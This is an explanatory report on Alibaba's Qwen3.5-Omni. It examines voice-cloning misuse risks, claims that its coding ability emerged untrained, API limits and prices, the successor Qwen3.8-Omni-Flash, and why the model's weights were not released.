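Cloning raises further questions, such as whether the service accepts voice samples of well-known politicians and whether it will generate threats or requests for money in a cloned voice. Outside researchers can investigate many of these through the API, but if the service blocks a request, they may not be able to tell whether the model refused or a separate filter stopped it.

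### Does API-only access prevent misuse?

API-only access gives Alibaba more control over voice cloning. It stores each voice under a customer's account, so it can delete the voice or close the account. If it keeps suitable logs, it may be able to trace a fake recording to the customer who made it. It could also introduce a consent check or a watermark for all customers at once. If the weights were released, users could run the model without these safeguards.

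The benefit is limited because people can already download the weights of other cloning tools, including F5-TTS and Alibaba's own CosyVoice 2. On Seed-TTS, which tests reading short texts in a copied voice, F5-TTS has an error rate of 1.83% in English and 1.56% in Chinese. CosyVoice 2 has rates of 2.57% and 1.45%, and Plus has rates of 1.26% and 0.99%. A listener would hardly notice these differences in a short message. Qwen also publishes Qwen3-TTS, a speech generator that users can run on their own computers. One version has preset speakers and follows instructions such as to sound angry.

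Access to Qwen3.5-Omni makes little difference to someone who wants to fake a short recording. A stronger reason to control access is that the model can hold a live conversation in a cloned voice, replying within a few seconds. A skilled developer could build something similar from downloadable programs, but Alibaba's service makes it much easier.

Offering the model only through an API protects people only if Alibaba uses the control this gives it. After the free quota, a customer can create 1,000 cloned voices, the limit for one account, for $10. The documentation describes no step in which Alibaba contacts the speakers or asks for evidence that they consented.

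## Whether writing code from speech and video emerged untrained

The Decoder reported that in one of Alibaba's launch demonstrations, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus builds a working Snake game from a spoken description and a video clip. Alibaba calls this audio-visual vibe coding. "Vibe coding" informally means programming by telling a model what you want, usually in typed messages, and letting it write the code. With a recording, the user can also point at part of a screen and say "make this bigger".

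In the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, the Qwen team calls the skill "an emergent capability". The Decoder, paraphrasing the team, adds that nobody had specifically trained the model for it and that it was a by-product of scaling up multimodal training. The argument runs as follows:

1. The model can write working code from spoken instructions and video.
2. No training data targeted this skill.
3. The skill appeared as the team scaled up omnimodal training.
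4. The skill is therefore emergent.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Their definition doesn't mention training data, so an ability can be emergent in this sense even if the developers trained for it.

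An ability is also commonly called emergent if a model combines skills it learned separately to do something it wasn't taught. For example, a model that learned to translate French into English and English into Japanese might then be able to translate French into Japanese. A small model might do this too, and the ability might improve gradually with size. Alibaba's claim draws on both meanings, since "scaling" suggests that the ability appeared suddenly and "not specifically trained" suggests that the model combined existing skills in a new way.

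*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2023 objection by Schaeffer and colleagues that sudden jumps might come from the choice of score. Suppose a program has 100 tokens and works only if all of them are right. If errors are independent, a model that gets 95% of tokens right writes a working program 0.6% of the time. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Small gains in accuracy per token thus produce large jumps in the share of working programs. The same can happen with a Snake game if it is scored only on whether it runs.

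Later work suggests that the choice of score doesn't explain every jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly from different random seeds, which set their initial weights. On some tasks the models split into two clusters, one that succeeded and one that failed, and the clusters remained when the researchers used smooth measures of error. Larger models succeeded more often, so a developer who trains one model of each size may see a jump where the odds of success changed gradually.

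*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines how abilities emerge in small language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. An ability appeared abruptly during training when a model learned attention patterns that the task required, and the timing varied with the seed. Abilities can therefore emerge suddenly, but one successful model is not enough to establish that this happened.

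### Can the model do it?

The Snake demonstration shows that Plus succeeded at least once. Alibaba hasn't published a success rate for the skill or said how many attempts it made. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of producing at least one working game in 20 tries.

Snake is also an easy test. Programmers have published many versions of it, so a model that recognises the word "snake" can write most of the game from what it learned in training. A harder test would show an unusual rule in the video, such as the snake shrinking when it touches a wall, and leave that rule out of the spoken description. The resulting game would show whether the model had used the video.

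Work on writing code from video predates Qwen3.5-Omni. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey, traces attempts to extract program logic from visual demonstrations back to 2018. In *Animation2Code*, Ji, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) asked five models, not including Qwen3.5-Omni, to recreate web animations from silent videos. The best models' code almost always ran, and the results looked similar to the originals, scoring up to 0.84 out of 1 for appearance. But no model scored above 0.32 for motion, so a program that runs and looks right may still behave differently from the one in the clip. Giving Gemini 3 Flash 16 frames per second instead of two raised its motion score only from 0.30 to 0.32.

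The one benchmark with results for Plus, *Omni2Web* (Han, Xing and colleagues, 2026), uses 918 screen recordings in which people ask for changes to a webpage while pointing with the cursor. A typical recording lasts about two minutes and contains around 15 requests, including some that cancel earlier ones. The model receives the recording and the page's code and must return the edited code. The test is not independent, because most of the researchers work at Alibaba and the corresponding author, Jin Xu, has the same role on Qwen3.5-Omni's technical report.

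Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 29.6 out of 100 and came ninth of 15 models, behind Gemini 3.5 Flash at 51.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 34.1. Half of the score is for making the requested edits, and a fifth is for leaving the rest of the page alone, so a model that returned the page unchanged would get 20 points. Plus scored 75.5% for leaving the rest of the page alone but only 11.9% for making the edits.

The second figure may be somewhat too low. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the edits, and its scores were about 11 points lower than a human evaluator's on a small sample from four models. Plus still ranked fifth of six models when the researchers tried two other graders. The benchmark tests edits to existing pages, not new programs, so Plus could do better at writing a simple game from scratch. On this evidence, the model can write code from speech and video, but not reliably.

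### Did any training data target it?

The ability to write code from speech and video may have emerged untrained in the narrow sense that nobody collected recorded requests and paired them with finished programs. But the technical report doesn't say that the team kept such data out of training, and the team did train the model on closely related tasks.

For Qwen3-VL, an earlier vision model, the team assembled examples of converting app screenshots into web code, pictures into SVG (a format that describes drawings as text), and flowcharts into code, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*. Alibaba Cloud doesn't say whether it reused these examples for Qwen3.5, the model Qwen3.5-Omni started from. It probably did, since it trained Qwen3.5 on far more visual material than it used for the previous generation.

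Qwen3.5-Omni then learned from a specialist coding teacher, and the team trained it to answer spoken questions as it answers typed ones. The team doesn't list the subjects of those questions. If some were requests for code, the model was trained to write code from speech, and only the video input was new.

The videos with sound may also have contained relevant examples. Programming tutorials are common online, and in many of them a narrator explains a program while writing it on the screen. The team doesn't describe the videos it used, so outsiders can't tell how many were tutorials.

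### Did it appear with scale?

"Scale" could mean more parameters, more data or more kinds of input. The Qwen team doesn't say which it meant, or at what point in training the skill appeared. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes two measures from an early study of emergence: "linearity", for steady improvement with size, and "breakthroughness", for success only above some size. Both require results from models of several sizes, but the Qwen team gives no audio-visual coding scores for Flash, Light or Qwen3-Omni.

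A comparison with Qwen3-Omni alone wouldn't settle the question, because Plus differs from it in much more than size. In Omni2Web, two smaller models, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Gemma 4 12B, couldn't attempt the editing task because the recording and the page's code exceeded their context limits. If a chart showed them at zero, the skill would seem to emerge in larger models, though the zeros would reflect only those limits.

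Two benchmarks measure related skills. On LiveCodeBench, which tests coding from written problems, Flash scores 56.6 and Plus 65.6. *Vision2Code* (2026) tests whether models can write code that reproduces an image. On that test, the Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters averages 1.60 and the one with 397 billion averages 2.41.

The averages hide large differences between subjects. For charts, the smaller Qwen3.5 model scores 3.10 and the larger one 3.22, so size hardly matters. For chemistry, the scores are 0.07 and 0.92, which may be emergence, but two sizes aren't enough to tell whether the improvement was sudden or gradual. The smaller model can turn some images into code, so at least this part of the skill doesn't require hundreds of billions of parameters.

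### A combination of trained skills

The rival explanation is that Plus identifies the request in the recording and then writes the code, using skills it learned separately. It codes from text almost as well as Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct, the related model without audio, which scores 67.1 on LiveCodeBench. Its image skills come from Qwen3.5. If the training on spoken questions worked, a model that can code from a typed request and a picture should also be able to do so when the request is spoken.

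This could still count as emergence in the sense that the model wasn't trained on the combination, but it would be much less surprising because the team deliberately trained the model to use its existing skills with spoken input.

Han and colleagues came close to testing this explanation. They had Plus write a list of instructions from each recording, without seeing the page's code. Then they gave the list and the code, without the recording, to either Plus or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which accepts only text. They also tried both models with complete instructions based on human annotations.

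| Source of the request | Model that edits the code | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Plus | 29.6 |
| Plus's own instructions | Plus | 45.2 |
| Human-written instructions | Plus | 67.4 |
| Plus's own instructions | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.3 |
| Human-written instructions | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.4 |

The first score covers all 918 recordings, and the others cover a sample of 300. The sampling probably doesn't explain the gap, because Plus scored only 32.4 for direct editing on another sample of 300.

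Plus does much better when it first writes the request down as a list and then edits the page. The recording contains everything in that list and more, so a model that coded well directly from recordings shouldn't need the list. Gemini 3.5 Flash comes closer to not needing one, scoring 51.2 when editing directly and 53.5 on the sample when working from its own list. The length of the combined input may partly explain Plus's low direct score, so the experiment doesn't show how the model works internally. It does suggest that Plus is better at the two separate steps than at coding directly from recordings, the ability Alibaba advertised.

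Plus is very good at the first of these skills, recovering instructions. It scored 49.1, the highest of 17 models, though its lead over Claude Opus 5 (48.9) is too small to be meaningful. It also relies on the timing of sound and picture. When the researchers shifted the soundtrack by five seconds, its score on the sample fell from 48.4 to 34.7, mostly because it chose the wrong parts of the page. Matching the word "this" to the cursor's position at that moment takes more than transcription, but Alibaba trained the model on video with sound and gave it time stamps for this kind of matching.

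Other systems can also handle recordings by combining separate skills. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) describes coding agents that accept only text and images. They write programs to extract transcripts and frames, and match or beat omnimodal models on several audio-video benchmarks.

The combination is the more likely explanation for Plus, because the team has described the training it relies on and no measurements support a sudden appearance with scale.

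### An experiment to separate the explanations

Alibaba could test the two explanations by removing recordings that come with matching code from the training data, then training models of several sizes on the rest. It would need to train each size with several random seeds, because a single model might succeed or fail by luck. It could also train some versions without the coding teacher, and others without the stage that aligns spoken and typed questions.

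Each model would then build unfamiliar programs from recordings. Separate tests would measure how well it writes down what a recording asks for and how well it codes from complete written instructions. Each program's score should be the share of requested features that work, so that a nearly correct program gets some credit.

If the skill combines understanding spoken requests with writing code, scores on recordings should follow scores on separate tests of those two abilities. A model that understands half of the requested features and correctly codes half of those would deliver 25% of them. At 80% for each step, it would deliver 64%. The combined score can therefore rise faster than either of its parts. Removing the coding teacher or the alignment stage should also lower the combined score.

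If the ability emerges with scale, the score for writing code from recordings should jump at some model size, with most seeds, without a comparable improvement in the separate tests. If the score collapses at every size after the matching recordings are removed from the training data, the model had learned the skill from that data.

Outside researchers can run part of this experiment through the API by giving Flash and Plus the same requests as recordings, as instructions the models write themselves, and as complete instructions written by people. They can't remove training data or retrain the models with other seeds. Open weights would let them examine how the model combines speech and video, but they would still need the training data to check whether it had seen similar examples.

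## Variants, limits and prices for API users

Outside researchers and other customers use Qwen3.5-Omni through Alibaba Cloud Model Studio, the company's service for running AI models over the internet. Model Studio offers the model in two regions, Beijing and Singapore, each with its own access key. For the Beijing region, Alibaba stores data and runs the model in mainland China. For the Singapore region, it stores data in Singapore but may run the model anywhere outside mainland China, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* of 1 April 2026. Neither region suits a company that must keep its recordings in the United States or the European Union.

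At launch, people could also try the model without programming, in the Qwen Chat app or in demos on Hugging Face and ModelScope, two sites where developers share AI models.

### Model names

The API has four models. "qwen3.5-omni-plus" and "qwen3.5-omni-flash" respond in text or speech to requests about text or uploaded files. "qwen3.5-omni-plus-realtime" and "qwen3.5-omni-flash-realtime" are for live conversations. According to the launch guide, the server closes a live session after 120 minutes.

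Each model name also has a version dated 2026-03-15, for customers who want a model that stays the same. But for requests about files, cloned voices work only with the undated names, according to Alibaba Cloud's developer guide. Customers making such requests therefore can't use a cloned voice with a version that is certain not to change.

Light, the smallest of the announced variants, is in neither the model list of 1 April nor the price list of late November, so Alibaba most likely never offered it to API customers.

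### Advertised limits and actual limits

The figures announced at launch, ten hours of audio and 400 seconds of 720p video, describe what fits in the model's context window. The API has different limits and accepts up to three hours of audio and one hour of video.

Three hours of audio take 75,600 tokens at the API's rate of 7 per second, less than a third of the window. Alibaba doesn't explain why it sets the limit at three hours. Qwen's *Audio and video file understanding*, a guide for developers, lists that limit under file size and allows up to 2,048 audio files in one request, so customers may be able to split a longer recording into several files. Ten hours would still not fit, because according to the April model list, 65,536 tokens of the window are reserved for the answer and 196,608 are available for the input, enough for about 7.8 hours of sound.

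In its launch guide, Alibaba Cloud recommends much shorter audio recordings for good results: under an hour for a quick review with a simple prompt, under two minutes for standard analysis, and under one minute for a detailed description of a complex scene.

The two video figures differ because the 400 seconds assume full 720p frames, while the API lowers the picture quality of longer videos. The table shows what Alibaba's token calculator gives for a 720p video:

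| Length | Frames used | One frame every | Frame size | Tokens for the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 120 | 0.5 s | 1,056 × 576 | 35,642 |
| 6 min 40 s | 800 | 0.5 s | 896 × 480 | 168,002 |
| 10 minutes | 1,200 | 0.5 s | 736 × 384 | 165,602 |
| 1 hour | 2,048 | 1.76 s | 544 × 288 | 156,674 |

In videos of up to almost five minutes, every frame keeps the largest size the calculator allows. Beyond that, the token count stays roughly the same and the picture gets coarser as the video gets longer. This fits Qwen's advice to keep videos under four minutes for standard analysis and under two for complex scenes or several speakers. The hour-long video takes 181,874 tokens with its soundtrack, just below the maximum input.

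### Prices

In early April the model was still in preview, and customers paid only for tools such as web search. By late November, Alibaba charged for all input and output. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* gave these standard prices, in yuan per million tokens:

| Model and region | Text, images, video in | Audio in | Text out | Speech out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus, Beijing | 7.00 | 53.00 | 40.00 | 213.00 |
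| Plus, Singapore | 10.49 | 82.44 | 62.20 | 329.74 |
| Flash, Beijing | 2.20 | 18.00 | 13.30 | 72.00 |
| Flash, Singapore | 3.00 | 22.48 | 16.49 | 89.18 |
| Plus real-time, Beijing | 10.00 | 80.00 | 60.00 | 300.00 |
| Plus real-time, Singapore | 15.74 | 123.65 | 92.93 | 464.64 |
| Flash real-time, Beijing | 3.30 | 27.00 | 20.00 | 107.00 |
| Flash real-time, Singapore | 4.12 | 33.72 | 24.73 | 132.65 |

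A yuan is worth roughly 14 US cents. Audio input costs about eight times as much per token as text input, and speech output costs about five times as much per token as text output. When the real-time versions speak, Alibaba does not charge for the transcript.

Most prices for Plus are about 55% higher in Singapore than in Beijing, and most prices for Flash are about 25% higher. The real-time versions mostly cost 40 to 50% more than the ordinary ones.

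New customers in Beijing get a million free tokens for Plus, enough for about 40 hours of audio input, and have 90 days to use them. Customers in Singapore get none. In April, Singapore had a free quota and Beijing had none.

Other websites list different prices. For example, Dataconomy, citing Artificial Analysis data, lists Plus at $0.40 per million input tokens and $4.80 per million output tokens, with no separate price for audio. That input price is less than a third of what Alibaba charges for text input in Singapore.

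### What an hour of audio and a ten-minute call cost

With Plus in Beijing, a written summary of an hour-long meeting recording costs 1.38 yuan (about $0.19) if the summary is 1,000 tokens, or around 750 words. The recording takes 25,200 audio tokens (3,600 seconds at 7 tokens per second), which cost 1.34 yuan at 53 yuan per million tokens. The summary adds 0.04 yuan.

If the user and the model each speak for five minutes in a live conversation, the API counts 2,100 tokens of input (7 per second) and 3,750 tokens of output (12.5 per second). With the real-time version of Plus in Beijing, the input costs 0.17 yuan and the output 1.13 yuan. The model's speech makes up almost nine tenths of the bill, so a customer can save money by instructing the model to keep its answers short.

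The table shows the same two examples for other models, in yuan:

| Model | Hour of audio, Beijing | Hour of audio, Singapore | Conversation, Beijing | Conversation, Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 1.38 | 2.14 | 1.29 | 2.00 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

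The conversation figures for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash assume that its real-time version counts speech at the same rates as Qwen3.5-Omni.

All the conversation figures also assume that Alibaba bills each second of speech once. A model has to process the earlier conversation at every turn, and many services charge for it again each time. If Alibaba charged for the user's speech this way, it would bill 22,050 audio input tokens instead of 2,100 for a conversation of 20 equal exchanges. With Plus in Beijing, the conversation would cost 2.89 yuan instead of 1.29.

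Comparing models by price per token can be misleading. In Beijing, Qwen3-Omni-Flash costs 15.8 yuan per million audio tokens, while the newer Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash costs 18. But the older model uses 12.5 tokens for each second of input instead of 7, so an hour of audio costs about 57% more. It also accepts only 20 minutes of audio at a time, so a customer summarizing an hour-long recording would need three requests and would have to combine the results.

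The same applies to Gemini, because Google counts audio tokens at its own rate. For customers outside China, a Gemini model is cheaper than Plus for audio input if an hour costs less than 2.08 yuan (about $0.29).

### Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash

On 18 September 2026, less than six months after Qwen3.5-Omni, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. 凤凰网科技 reported that the new model cut the price of an hour of audio input by more than 98%, and of an hour of video with sound by more than 93%. The price list bears this out if the comparison is with Plus in Beijing:

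| Input in Beijing | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour of audio | 1.34 yuan | 0.45 yuan | 0.02 yuan |
| Hour of video with sound | 2.43 yuan | 0.80 yuan | 0.15 yuan |

Customers who were already using Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash save somewhat less, about 96% on audio and 82% on video. The cut is largest for audio because the new model has no audio surcharge, and every kind of input costs 0.8 yuan per million tokens. Cached input costs 0.1 yuan per million tokens, which helps customers who ask several questions about one recording.

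Unlike Qwen3.5-Omni, the new model reasons before it answers unless the customer turns this off, and Alibaba charges for the reasoning as output. In an example in Alibaba's documentation, the model generated 416 tokens of reasoning and a 53-token answer for a recording of about 16 seconds. At 2.7 yuan per million output tokens, even 10,000 tokens of reasoning cost less than 0.03 yuan.

The new model leads Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus by more than 26% in Alibaba's 30 tests. Part of that lead comes from tests of agents, in which a model plans and carries out a task with software tools. The new model scores 36.5 points higher on WildClawBench-MM and 22.3 points higher on AgenticVBench, and these two gains add about two points to an average over 30 tests. Some of the overall improvement may come from reasoning before answering, which Qwen3.5-Omni can't do.

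Alibaba also tested whether Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash could improve another model. Within 12 hours, it reduced the character error rate of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small older model, from 25.79% to 15.30% on recordings of Sichuan dialect. At the same time, the company published two supporting programs. TechNode describes Qwen-MM-Plugins as a tool for long-running tasks and Qwen-Live Harness as one for real-time use.

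The million-token context window could hold almost 40 hours of audio, but the API still accepts only three hours. The limit for video rose from one hour to two. A two-hour 720p video with its soundtrack takes about 207,000 tokens, more than Qwen3.5-Omni's maximum input. However, the new model still uses at most 2,048 frames, or one every 3.5 seconds for a video of that length.

Alibaba offers Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash in six regions, including four new ones in Hong Kong, Tokyo, Frankfurt and Virginia. The price in the new regions is the same as in Beijing. Under what Alibaba calls global deployment, the new regions store data locally, but Alibaba may process it elsewhere. A European customer can therefore keep recordings in Frankfurt but can't be sure the model runs in Europe.

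### What Qwen3.5-Omni is still for

At launch, Alibaba recommended Qwen3.5-Omni for analysing long videos, summarising meetings, writing captions, moderating content and live interaction. Alibaba Cloud now recommends other models for most of this:

| Task | Recommended model |
|---|---|
| Analysing recordings, writing summaries and subtitles | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash |
| Live conversation with sound and video | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime |
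| Live voice conversation with semantic turn detection | Qwen-Audio |
| Live translation | Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate-Flash-Realtime |
| Spoken answers about uploaded files | Qwen3.5-Omni |
| Speaking in a cloned voice | Qwen3.5-Omni or Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash-Realtime |

Customers still need Qwen3.5-Omni if they want to upload a file, such as a lecture, and get a spoken summary, perhaps in a cloned voice. The newer Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash answers only in text, and its real-time version can speak but works in live sessions. Alibaba also suggests Qwen3.5-Omni for spoken translations of files if the customer wants the model to search the web or follow a list of preferred terms.

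Alibaba still lists prices for the real-time versions of Qwen3.5-Omni but no longer recommends them for any task. Their successor supports the same languages and can also use cloned voices. By the estimate above, a ten-minute conversation with it costs about a twentieth as much as one with Plus at Beijing prices.

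## Why the weights were withheld, and whether that broke with earlier practice

On 16 February 2026 Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the largest open language model of the Qwen3.5 generation. Six weeks later it released Qwen3.5-Omni without weights. Several news outlets described this as a break with the company's open-source strategy. However, Alibaba had kept models closed before, and in August it published the weights of a model about six times the probable size of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus.

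### Open source, open weights and demos

Alibaba and many journalists call any model that people can download "open source". In software, source code is the text that programmers write, and anyone who has it can rebuild the program. A model's weights are instead the product of running training code on training data. A developer who has only the weights can run the model and train it further, but can't repeat the original training or find out what was in the data.

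The OSAI Index rates the openness of AI models on much more than their weights. Its criteria include whether the developer has published a datasheet about the training data, and whether approved open-source licences cover the whole project, "including all data sources and training pipeline code". Alibaba doesn't publish its training data, so its downloadable Qwen models have open weights but are not open source in this strict sense.

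The licence determines what people may do with a downloaded model. Apache 2.0, which Alibaba uses for many Qwen models, lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, even commercially, on conditions such as keeping the copyright notice. Alibaba has published other models under more restrictive licences, including one that allows only research use.

Qwen put a demo of Qwen3.5-Omni on Hugging Face, where people can try the model on a web page, but the demo's files don't include the weights. They take up only 50.4 kilobytes, while the weights of the much smaller Qwen3-Omni take up 70.5 gigabytes. Almost all of the 50.4 kilobytes is a single program, which most likely forwards each request to Alibaba's servers. Qwen calls this the "Offline Demo", probably because users upload finished recordings instead of talking to the model live.

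| | Demo | API only | Open weights | Open source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Usually the developer's servers | The developer's servers | Any suitable computer | Any suitable computer |
| Can users train it further? | No | Only if the developer offers this | Yes, within the licence | Yes |
| Can outsiders inspect the training data? | No | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Available for Qwen3.5-Omni? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

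### Reports that the weights were available

Some websites reported that people could download Qwen3.5-Omni. AI Productivity's *Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni Processes Text, Audio, Images, and Video in One Model*, for example, listed all three variants and stated that the weights "are open source on Hugging Face". The writer may have mistaken the demo for a download or confused the model with its predecessor.

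Light would have been the most natural variant to publish, because it is the smallest and Alibaba seems never to have offered it through the API. But there is no sign of it among the team's published models. A list of Qwen's model collections on Hugging Face, from between April and August 2026, includes Qwen3-Omni, the speech recogniser Qwen3-ASR and the speech generator Qwen3-TTS, but not Qwen3.5-Omni. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* covers only Plus and Flash, and directs readers to the API and demos.

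Qwen's dated log of open releases on GitHub also lists no Omni model up to 14 August 2026. This is weaker evidence, because the log leaves out Qwen3-Omni, which Alibaba certainly published.

Alibaba almost certainly didn't publish weights for any of the three variants at launch, and there is no sign that it had released any by early December. The Decoder wrote in March that Alibaba hadn't published the weights "yet", but a later release has become unlikely now that the company has a newer Omni model. Outside researchers can test Plus and Flash through the API, but not Light.

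### What Alibaba had published before

Each earlier generation of the Omni line had at least one version that people could download. During the same period, Alibaba kept several other models closed:

| Model | Released | Weights | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | March 2025 | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | April 2025 | Open | Research only |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B | September 2025 | Open | Apache 2.0 |
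| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | September 2025 | Closed | None |
| Qwen3-TTS-Flash | September 2025 | Closed | None |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed | None |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | February 2026 | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | March 2026 | Closed | None |

*Better Multimodal Performance With Open Weights* welcomed Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the first of the Omni line, as a step forward for small multimodal models. But even in this line, Alibaba had sometimes reserved commercial rights. The 3-billion-parameter version could run on a good laptop, but companies needed a separate licence from Alibaba to use it in commercial products (Fast Feed, *Qwen swings for a double with 2.5-Omni-3B model*).

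When Alibaba launched the Qwen3 family in April 2025, it said that all the models were open source, according to Fortune (2025). By September, it had added Qwen3-Max, its largest language model at the time, with closed weights, while publishing smaller models such as Qwen3-Omni, according to *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*. Hwang, a reporter for the Korean news site DigitalToday, also reports that Alibaba kept this trillion-parameter model proprietary.

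On the day it published Qwen3-Omni, Alibaba released the speech generator Qwen3-TTS-Flash through its API only, as Willison noted at the time. It later published weights for speech generators called Qwen3-TTS, so an API-only launch doesn't rule out a later open release of the same kind of model.

Alibaba had also kept one version of Qwen3-Omni closed. Qwen lists three downloadable versions: Instruct, which answers directly in text or speech; Thinking, which reasons first and answers only in text; and Captioner, which describes sounds. The hosted Qwen3-Omni-Flash is not among them. It differed from the open model, since it could speak Thai as well as the open model's ten languages. There is no sign that Alibaba released the weights of the improved version of December 2025. Three months before Qwen3.5-Omni came out, API customers therefore had a better Omni model than the ones people could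 download.

Qwen3.5-Omni was the first generation of the Omni line with no downloadable version. Alibaba's other hosted Qwen3.5 models didn't set a precedent for this. Qwen3.5-Plus, for example, was nominally closed, but it was a hosted version of the open 397-billion-parameter model with a longer context window and extra tools. Neither Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus nor Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash has an open counterpart.

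### What Alibaba said and what others inferred

Alibaba does not appear to have publicly explained why it withheld the model's weights. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes the model as "publicly accessible via API" but doesn't compare this with the previous release. According to The Edge Singapore, the company stressed a few days after the launch that it would continue to release open-source models. This statement of general policy doesn't explain why Qwen3.5-Omni was an exception.

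Journalists and analysts mostly inferred a commercial motive. OODA Loop's *Alibaba's New Multimodal AI Model is Not Open-Source*, a summary of a longer news briefing, says that Alibaba wanted to earn more from business customers instead of letting everyone download the model for free. It calls the decision a sign of a "potential change" in strategy.

Qwen3.5-Omni was one of three closed models that Alibaba released within days of each other. OODA Loop's *Alibaba Unveils Third Closed-Source AI Model in Focus on Profit* reported that the others were an upgrade to an image generator and Qwen3.6-Plus, a model for agents released on 2 April. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, saw the three releases as part of a longer pattern. Newer versions of Qwen's image models and Alibaba's Wan video models were available on Civitai, a commercial platform, but not on Hugging Face.

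### The case for a commercial motive

Publishing weights under Apache 2.0 lets other cloud companies host the model and sell access without paying Alibaba, and lets large customers run it themselves. This matters because, as chairman Joe Tsai has explained, Alibaba earns money from cloud services and from running models, not from the models themselves. If it withholds the weights, everyone who wants the model has to use Alibaba's service.

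The timing also fits a commercial motive. In the spring of 2026 Alibaba was restructuring to earn more from AI, partly to make up for weakness in its e-commerce business, according to The Edge Singapore. In March it launched Wukong, an agent service for companies, and raised some cloud and storage prices by as much as 34%. The Decoder reports that Alibaba's cloud division faced strong competition from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Citing Bloomberg, it also reports that Alibaba was aiming for $100 billion in AI revenue over five years.

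ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* places the decision in a wider trend. Z.ai was also releasing a closed model, GLM-5-Turbo, and ByteDance and Kuaishou kept their leading video models proprietary. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers needed to earn money because they had far less access to investment than their American competitors. It estimates that Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, and about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI.

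This argument applies better to start-ups than to Alibaba, which can pay for research from its other businesses. But Alibaba still had to justify the expense, and its e-commerce business was under pressure. Other companies also closed models at about the same time, which makes an explanation specific to Qwen less necessary.

Alibaba's pricing suggests that immediate profit wasn't the main aim, because Qwen3.5-Omni was almost free at first and its successor is far cheaper. Low prices could still serve a commercial strategy by attracting companies that then buy other cloud services. Being the model's only seller would also help that strategy.

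### Junyang Lin's departure

Junyang Lin, the Qwen team's technical lead, announced his resignation on X shortly after midnight Beijing time on 4 March 2026. About thirteen hours later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, addressed staff at an emergency meeting. Willison quotes this account from the Chinese news site 36Kr, which calls Lin a key figure in promoting Alibaba's open-source models.

Other senior researchers followed, including the leads for coding models, post-training and Qwen3.5's vision work, according to The Decoder. The immediate cause was reportedly a reorganisation that would have put a researcher hired from Google's Gemini team in charge. Wu responded by creating a "Foundation Model Task Force". Shopifreaks' *Alibaba releases Qwen3.5-Omni as a proprietary model* (2026) reports that the company also put all its AI teams in one division under Wu.

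Alibaba released Qwen3.5-Omni without open weights 26 days after Lin, their strongest advocate, resigned. The departure may well have weakened the case inside the company for publishing the weights, but no one involved seems to have publicly given it as a reason for withholding them.

Other releases also count against this explanation. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, Qwen3-TTS-Flash and Qwen3-Omni-Flash closed while Lin was there. After he left, it published new open language models on 16 and 22 April, and later the largest open Qwen model so far. The reorganisation might have influenced both his resignation and the decision on Qwen3.5-Omni, without either causing the other.

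### Size, cost and misuse

Size can't have prevented Alibaba from publishing Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. The model has hundreds of billions of parameters, so few people could run it at home, but Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 model takes up 807 gigabytes, and the model it published in August has 2.4 trillion parameters. Size also can't explain why Alibaba withheld Flash and Light. A large model costs more to train, which gives a company more reason to recover the expense, but that is part of the commercial explanation.

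Alibaba apparently hasn't cited fear of misuse, which would be a more specific reason to withhold the weights because Qwen3.5-Omni can hold a live conversation in a cloned voice. The company has also published the weights of Qwen3-TTS, whose demo on the team's Hugging Face page offers voice cloning, according to Qwen.

Alibaba could also have published part of Qwen3.5-Omni. The downloadable Thinking version of Qwen3-Omni contains no Talker, so it can analyse recordings but can't generate speech. Releasing Qwen3.5-Omni without its Talker would have given researchers and companies most of its ability to understand sound and video, without voice cloning. Alibaba did not do this, which suggests that voice misuse wasn't its main concern.

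DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, set safety conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable models, according to a TechNode headline of 4 December 2026. Alibaba has made no comparable public statement about Qwen3.5-Omni.

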